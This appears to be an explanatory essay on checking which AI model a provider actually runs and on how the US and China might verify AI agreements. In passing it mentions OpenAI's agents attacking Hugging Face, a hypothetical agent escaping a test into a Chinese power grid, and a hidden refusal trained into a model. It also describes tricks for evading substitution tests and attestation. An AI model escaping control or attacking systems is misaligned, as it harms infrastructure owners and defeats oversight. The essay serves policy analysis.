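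The tester sends the same prompts to both, several times each, and cuts the answers to a fixed number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. For any two answers to a prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. Let A be the average count for two answers from the reference, B for two answers from the provider, and C for one answer from each. Apart from scaling, the test measures

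A + B − 2C.

If both sources run the same model with the same settings, A + B − 2C is zero on average. If A and B are both 12 and C is 9, the result is 6. To check whether chance could explain a result of 6, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate after each shuffle. If very few shuffles give a result as large as 6, the sources probably differ.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, this test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints that nine companies offered for four Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of the endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, and Perplexity's endpoints failed every test.

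Some of the differences were as large as if the provider had used an entirely different model. But the test cannot distinguish a swapped model from quantisation, a watermark or a badly implemented setting, so these results are not evidence of fraud. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the output. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, but the code is public, so others can repeat the test.

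The test works less well against a provider that is trying to hide something. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a quantised model, the same kind of test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and use the real model only for those. Even without such tricks, benchmarks are poor at detecting quantisation. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. A customer might reasonably accept a copy that good, but a copy with a similar average score can still fail at the task the customer cares about.

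A strict test would wrongly flag honest providers for substitution, because they choose different temperatures (a setting for how random the wording is), discourage repetition or add default instructions, usually without documenting any of it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, try to separate these changes from real substitution. They run the claimed model themselves and calculate how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. They then adjust the temperature in their calculation until the batch as a whole looks typical, which removes most differences that affect every answer, and count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. An endpoint fails if it has more of these than honest configurations normally produce. In the main experiments, the limit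 was between five and eight out of 200 answers.

The false-alarm rate did not exceed 6.9% at any of the 26 endpoints that the study treated as honest. The table shows how often the test detected a simulated provider that offered Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese model, but answered 10% of ordinary requests with something else.

| Substitute | Caught with 200 requests | Caught with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
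| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows cover the same older model on two platforms, so how a company runs the substitute can determine whether the test detects it. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including one by Gao and colleagues, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the short-answer experiments, although this comparison comes from the new test's own developers.

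In at least 79% of audits, the new test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions, while heavily quantised endpoints passed when the answers were short. *AgentProv* (2026) avoids the first problem by comparing a model's choice of tools, which added instructions rarely change. It detected all 630 substitutions in its experiments. Quantisation remains difficult to detect, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that a tester's chance of detecting it depends on the model and the questions.

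### When the seller supplies the reference

All these tests need a reference the customer can trust. Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model and run it as the reference, but for a closed model, the customer's only reference is usually the developer's own service.

A customer can check a reseller by comparing its endpoint's answers with those from the official endpoint. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask both endpoints to pick a letter, number or colour. If blue makes up 70% of the official endpoint's answers but 40% of the reseller's, the two are probably running different models or settings. With 250 requests, costing under five cents in the cases Miao and colleagues priced, the method detected most full substitutions among 16 models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. It sometimes flagged changes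 in settings too.

Some resellers seem to be selling a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to frontier models without the official price or regional limits. It identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Of 24 endpoints at three popular services, 11 failed a fingerprint test and three more differed substantially from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a medical test through Google and about 37% through the shadow services. A fingerprint match is only probabilistic evidence, and the three services weren't a random sample. Still, restrictions on who can use a model may push some excluded users towards the suppliers that are hardest to trust.

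Nobody can check the developer in the same way. If Anthropic had served every customer a quantised Claude from the first day, a comparison with its official endpoint would find nothing wrong. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that customers of a closed model can only compare the service with its own past output. That can reveal a change, but not whether it was an honest update or a hidden saving. Customers could pool their samples to check whether some get a worse model than others, but this would not reveal a degraded model served to everyone.

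Output tests cannot verify billing, which matters because many models produce hidden reasoning that customers pay for by the token. *From Models to Services* reports that one method, which lets customers check the token count and look for invented reasoning, detects up to 94.7% of cheating. However, this method needs the provider's cooperation. Output tests also cannot show whether the provider kept the customer's questions.

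Customers therefore have the weakest checks where capability is most concentrated.

### One request through remote attestation

Remote attestation checks the provider's computer rather than the model's answers. It is part of confidential computing, in which hardware isolates a program and its data even from the people who operate the machine. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a detailed example, a service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac.

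Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and checks the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for a secret key inside the server's chip. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit. Engineers call this hash a measurement. The customer's device will send data only to a server that passes the following checks.

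| Step | What it establishes | Whom the customer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The chip measures the software | Which software the server loaded | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
| The chip signs the measurement and the server's public key | A chip with a certified key made the statement | Whoever issued the certificate and protects the chip from physical attack |
| The device checks the signature | Nobody altered the statement on the way | The maker of the device's software |
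| The device looks for the measurement in a public log | The provider has listed this release | The people who inspect releases, and the log's operator, who must show everyone the same log |
| The device encrypts the request with the server's public key | Only a holder of the matching secret key can read it | The authors of the server's software, who could have left a leak |

The signed statement has to cover the server's public key. Otherwise a provider could present a statement from a machine running the promised model and send the customer's data to a different one.

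Apple promises to publish the software for each release within 90 days of listing it in the log, or sooner if an update replaces it. A device might therefore send data for up to three months to software that outsiders cannot yet inspect. The log still discourages abuse, because Apple cannot later remove a release from it without being detected.

The slowdown from confidential computing seems manageable. In an experiment with a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip, Cai and colleagues found that it reduced tokens per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. A frontier model spread over many chips may slow down more.

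Attestation can also help with closed models, because a hash identifies a file of weights without revealing the weights themselves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure service for confidential AI publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. It also reports that Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference. With such a system, a customer could tell when the developer changed the model, even if the outputs looked much the same.

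### When one company vouches for itself

In Apple's original system, Apple designed the chip, issued the certificate, wrote the server's software, published the log and made the device that checked it all. Such a system protects customers well against a careless administrator or a rogue employee, but less well against a decision by Apple itself. A dishonest release would still leave a permanent entry in the log. Private AI Compute, Google's 2025 service for running Gemini on its own TPU chips, has the same problem. Google's technical brief links to a public review of the service by NCC Group, so at least one outside security company has examined it.

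Apple has since divided these roles among more companies. In June 2026 it extended its service to Google's data centres for the hardest tasks, such as complex reasoning. The servers there combine Intel processors, Nvidia chips and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the software attestation for components that could leak user data relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is a component whose output everyone else has to accept. If each of two roots had an independent 2% chance of being compromised, there would be a 0.04% chance that both were.

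Apple still writes or approves all the software, but Google now operates the machines. Apple cannot quietly alter hardware in Google's building, and Apple's devices will not accept any software Google runs there without Apple's approval. Apple planned to add the full protections gradually over the summer. Each additional supplier also adds risk, because an accidental flaw in its hardware or software could expose data.

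Physical control matters because the owner of the building is well placed to attack the chip. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used inexpensive equipment on a server's memory to extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign such statements. Someone with those keys could make an unprotected machine look protected. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may get into some servers, so it hides users' identities from the system that assigns requests. An attacker who got in would receive a small, random share of requests and could not pick out one person's.

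Outsiders can provide some of the independent checking that an integrated provider lacks, most obviously by inspecting published code. Anyone can download Apple's releases, check the log's consistency and run the software on a Mac, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. AppleInsider notes that the Mac version has minor modifications, but researchers can compare the original binaries with the measurements in the log. Google Cloud describes an open-source host system, developed with Apple, for the servers in Google's own data centres. Publication helps only if somebody competent reads the code, which is presumably why Apple also pays for reports of serious flaws.

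A log is more convincing if someone other than the provider also keeps a copy. A dishonest operator could show one log to researchers and a different one to a victim, and they would discover this only by comparing the logs. An independent organisation can also check the attestations the hardware produces. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert, which issues security certificates for websites, provides a separate attestation for some of Google's confidential machines.

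Hardware is harder for outsiders to inspect. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, Intel, 2026) describes joint work with Google on the security of Intel's confidential-computing technology. Google has good reason to review the technology carefully because its cloud depends on it, but Google also profits when customers believe it is secure. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* says that Google's security chips use published designs such as OpenTitan. Experts can check a published design for mistakes, but they cannot tell from the design whether the factory followed it.

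Human auditors can examine what happened before a chip received its certificate. The chip's signature cannot show whether someone tampered with the server during that time. Apple (2026) had the accounting firm Ernst & Young examine its statements about how it controlled server preparation from May 2025 to April 2026.

Concentration among chip makers limits how independent these checks can be. Many attestations will depend partly on Nvidia because its chips are widely used. If its purchase of Hugging Face goes through, Nvidia will also own the site where many customers download their reference weights. Developers could easily reduce that dependence by publishing the hashes of their open models on their own websites.

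### Proofs that do not depend on the chip maker

Cryptographers are trying to let customers check which model a provider runs without having to trust the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to a model, such as a hash of its weights, and then attaches a proof to an answer showing that those weights produced it. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. The customer can check the proof within seconds, but the provider has to do far more computing to produce it.

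Proving has become much faster. The 2024 system zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published systems now take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. The two that report a comparison with ordinary inference are between ten and 1,000 times slower. *Sable* (2026) gives figures for a model with 32 billion parameters that work out at 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens, but its proofs don't hide the weights, so they wouldn't suit a developer that keeps its weights secret. FlashProve, a rival system, hides the weights and takes a similar amount of time per active parameter.

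Random audits could make proofs practical sooner. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to a model in advance, saves a small record of each answer, and produces proofs only for randomly chosen requests. If an auditor selects one answer in 1,000, after the provider has committed to it, a provider that uses a different model for 5,000 answers has a 99.3% chance of having at least one of them audited. If a proof takes 100 times as much computing as the answer, these audits add only 10% to the total computing.

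*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the time further by accepting weaker guarantees. Its method records a computation in about six milliseconds, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove the same computation. The weaker guarantees may be enough for a customer worried about a provider cutting costs, but a customer facing a determined attacker would want the stronger proof.

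None of these proofs stops the provider from reading or keeping the prompt. Customers who care about confidentiality would still need to use attested hardware or run the model themselves.

### What ran and whether it is safe

A verified model can still be dangerous. If a developer had trained a hidden refusal into it, as the Pentagon feared, the hash would still match.

Attestation can make other evidence about safety more useful. An evaluator could publish the hash of the model version it tested, and customers could then check that they were using the same version. Without this check, a provider could cite a favourable report on one version while running another.

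To be useful, the hash would have to cover the filters, standing instructions and tools around the model as well as its weights. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, differ only in their safeguards, so a hash of the weights alone might not distinguish them. Each time the provider changed a filter, instruction or tool, someone would have to decide whether the old safety tests still applied.

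Attestation also covers only the machines that take part, so a developer could prove which model answered every customer and still train a much stronger one in another building. The proof is enough for a customer who wants to know what it bought, but a rival or foreign government that wants to know what the developer is building would need evidence about the computers that serve no customers.

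## The United States and China: warning of incidents and checking limits

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. They have not agreed to limit what they train, and neither can inspect the other's data centres. Warnings can be useful without inspections, but a limit on training would be much harder to sustain if neither state could check that the other was complying.

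### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said so before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). Both governments included the point in their written summaries, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports.

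Formal talks on AI then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but he gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

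The two sides also approached the earlier talks differently. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that China treated them as one pillar of the whole relationship, much like climate talks, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. China suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. If it did the same with AI talks in a crisis, the two sides would lose the channel when they were most likely to misread each other.

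Trump ruled out limits on AI just before Xi's state visit in September. He wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The agreement from the visit covers only talks and warnings. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts.

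| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

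The close match is good evidence that the governments agreed on this much. The two accounts differ mainly over Trump's preferred name for the technology. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text keeps "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An AI agent that broke into a military network might fall under either arrangement.

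### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out, so they were not yet a shared agenda.

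Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan too, but Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) describes it as a plan for the whole relationship.

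Bessent made the most specific claim about the meeting, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The narrower 2024 promise about nuclear weapons is therefore better documented than the broader 2026 promise.

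Bessent also described the promise in several ways, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A warship that automatically fires at incoming missiles would break a rule requiring human involvement in any decision, but probably not a rule against autonomy in major actions. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour from a machine's list might satisfy both rules. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

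Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Outsiders would struggle to do so because the same software can recommend a strike or launch one, depending on a setting. The question is already practical because Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

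Trump said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations". In Shenzhen he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In its readout, China supported cooperation and human control in general terms but didn't specify which rules, if any, the two men had in mind.

### What a hotline can do without inspections

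Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident would be a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on its staff and on how much each government prioritised it. Trump and Xi will have another chance to settle such details at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

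If an American developer's agent escaped from a test and got into the control system of a Chinese electricity company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers into a system that an enemy would want to disable before a war. Christopher LaRoche, who wrote about the hotline for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A text published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also warns that rivals could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

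Washington could call to explain that the intrusion was an accident, but an attacker would probably say the same. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the intrusion was an attack, and an 80% chance that Washington would say it was an accident whether or not it was. They then learn nothing from the call, and their estimate stays at 30%.

A more useful call would give the addresses the agent is using, the accounts it has taken over, and a way to shut it down. An attacker would rarely reveal these because doing so would ruin the attack. If Chinese officials expect such a call after 80% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, the chance that they are facing an attack falls to

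(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 2.6%.

They can also check the details on their own network without inspecting anything in the United States. A hotline can therefore provide some verification, but only if the people using it understand the technology and are allowed to share details quickly. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests in EconoTimes that cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

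A government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. The attack on Hugging Face began in July, and OpenAI took nine days to connect it to its own agents. American officials would probably have had nothing to report before then. The victim could still use the channel to ask questions, and officials might gain some time by admitting that they don't know yet. To warn each other promptly, governments need prompt reports from developers, which current law often does not require. Having few developers helps because officials in Washington could call all of them within an hour.

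A hotline also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. American sceptics can fairly ask whether China would treat an AI hotline differently. An unanswered call might make matters worse, since the caller could take silence as a sign of guilt.

### What a limit on training would require

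A hotline can't verify that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check. Large training runs use thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to track than researchers or ideas.

In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a record of every large training run. When inspectors choose a chip, the developer has to show which run produced the chip's snapshots. The inspectors can then repeat a short stretch of that run and check that the declared data and code lead from one snapshot to the next. They could do this on computers that both sides trust, so the developer wouldn't have to give away its model. States would also track chips from the factory onwards to stop anyone from secretly stockpiling them.

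A working agreement would need several kinds of evidence, because each has gaps.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Where most of the chips are | A secret site, although a large one needs conspicuous amounts of power and cooling |
| Chip counts | Whether the declared stock matches what factories produced | Smuggled chips, or chips from a factory that keeps its records secret |
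| Inspections | Whether the chips and any monitoring devices are in place | Changes between visits |
| Evidence about workloads | Whether the chips trained a model, and on what scale | Training disguised as ordinary service to customers |

Evidence about workloads is probably the hardest to get. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, whereas small groups of chips can serve customers more or less independently, so network traffic helps distinguish training from serving. But in reinforcement learning a model also generates huge numbers of answers, which looks much like serving customers. A limit that covered reinforcement learning would therefore require evidence about a company's ordinary business as well.

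The two states would also have to trust the equipment that collects the evidence. Remote attestation relies on the chip's designer, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. American officials would presumably be just as wary of a statement signed by a Huawei chip. To reduce this dependence, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, so that if one failed, the others might still detect a breach. The layers include features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and human methods such as whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that some of the technology does not exist yet or lacks serious testing.

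*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, the 2026 proposal for an international authority with inspectors, addresses limits on research, which are harder to check than limits on frontier training runs. A research experiment can use far fewer chips than a frontier training run, so inspectors would have to look at much smaller groups of chips.

### Checking 300 chips

Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If 1% of a country's chips are breaking the rule, and inspectors check 300 at random, the probability that they find at least one is

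1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The size of the stock makes almost no difference, so 300 checks work about as well for three million chips as for 100,000. But inspectors need a complete list to choose from, and each check has to be reliable.

If all the offending chips are in a secret building, inspectors could check every chip on the list and find nothing. If each check detects a breach only half the time, the chance of catching at least one falls to 78%. False alarms could be an even bigger problem politically. If each check had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a compliant chip, an honest country would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. Inspectors would need a second, more careful test before anyone made an accusation.

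The share of a country's chips needed for a large training run also depends on how many chips it owns. About 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month, the threshold at which Anthropic's proposed federal rules would begin to apply to a training run. Those chips would be 1% of a stock of one million, but only 0.1% of ten million. With the larger stock, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of finding one of them. They would also need records of past work, such as Shavit's snapshots, because a cheater could otherwise stop before they arrived.

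### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced new limits on the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control office, now says its rules have forbidden such rentals since 2023, which the article says may surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia.

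Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by renting 400 chips at each of two connected sites.

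The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer, the operator must get a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), companies that already provide remote access above the threshold have 90 days to get one, which gives them until 17 February 2027. Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

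Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The legal basis is uncertain, for some of the same reasons as in the June order against Anthropic. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the bill in Congress that would give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

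The threshold is far below what frontier training requires. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations. The rule is meant to deny computing power to Chinese companies, not to check whether they are keeping an agreed limit. Still, it will produce some of the same information, including who owns and who rents chips abroad. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. But BIS can demand such records for its own purposes, while China receives no comparable information about American data centres.

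### How export controls affect inspections

Export controls give China a good reason to refuse inspections. Under inspections, China would have to provide a full list of its chips, including any smuggled ones, and American officials could use the list to find smuggling routes their controls had missed. Inspectors would also learn how well Chinese chips perform and how many China can make, which American officials would want to know before tightening the controls further. An international inspectorate could keep the details from both governments, but China would have to trust it to do so.

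An equal limit would also affect the two countries unequally. If both froze training at today's level, the United States would keep its lead. Bessent told CNBC that America "must stay ahead", so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably suspect that a freeze was another way to preserve that lead.

The controls may also make future inspections less effective. China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can buy with a licence, and Bessent thinks this is because China is building its own "chip stack". If China mostly used Huawei chips, inspectors would learn less from Nvidia's sales records and would need access to Chinese factories to count the Huawei chips.

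American officials have a reasonable argument for keeping the controls anyway. Relaxing them is one of the few things the United States could offer in exchange for inspections, and once China has the chips, Washington cannot take them back. The United States might start by licensing a small batch of chips on condition that inspectors could count them and monitor their use, then license more if the arrangement worked. This would follow Askell and colleagues' advice to open up gradually. It would work only if China wanted the chips badly enough, and its few orders for the H200 suggest that it may not.

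So far, the controls have not ended the talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days later, Xi still called for closer coordination on AI, though that is a much easier step than opening a data centre to inspectors.

### Doubts in both capitals

Both governments at first suspected that calls to slow AI down were meant to help the other side. Trump dismissed the fears behind them as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" that would benefit the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. Both suspicions have some basis, because a limit without inspections would favour whoever cheated and a freeze would favour whoever was ahead.

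Chinese sceptics can also point to Amodei's own essay, which argued that China should be actively prevented from becoming the dominant AI power. A commentary hosted by CISS expresses concern that the United States is setting much of the agenda and that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue. According to the commentary, Beijing is partly to blame because it has not publicly set out clear aims of its own.

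American sceptics have a good argument that a Chinese breach would be less likely to come to light than an American one. In 2026, employees, journalists, lawsuits and a company prospectus all revealed things about American developers that the companies might have preferred to keep private, and China has fewer such outlets. Whistleblower programmes, one of the methods Baker and colleagues describe, would probably also work less well in China, so checks there would have to rely more on inspections.

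Some of the American case is weaker. Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He may still be right that attackers use Chinese models, but that does not mean American models are safe.

Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. That seems right, since neither government has even asked for a limit on training. But in Gan's model of a pause between two countries, a secret violator needs less time to reach the frontier as computing power grows, so inspectors would have to work faster the later an agreement began.

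### How many sites and how many states

Inspection would be easiest if capability stayed concentrated. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, much of it in data centres too large to hide. Together, the United States and China could cover nearly all of the leading developers. Trump told reporters that no other country was close to the two, and public rankings mostly support that claim.

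More efficient training would change this. Suppose better methods cut the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model by two-thirds each year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, which is half the threshold in the November rule. In a stock of one million chips, inspectors would then need about 8,100 random checks instead of 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one of the chips used in the run. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips in less than two months, so dangerous training runs on this few chips may not be far off.

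As the number of chips needed falls, more countries have enough. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would eventually have to include countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which now appear in American export rules but do not take part in the dialogue. Each new member would add data centres that need inspecting and would want to protect its own secrets.

Open weights would widen the group further. A limit on training would not affect models that thousands of people have already downloaded, and adapting a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The two governments might therefore want a rule about publishing the weights of dangerous models. Compliance would be unusually easy to check, since anyone can see what a developer has published. But China would give up more under that rule because Chinese companies make the strongest open models, while the United States would give up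 more under a cap on the largest training runs. An agreement that included both might be fairer than either alone, although only the cap would require inspectors to enter a data centre.
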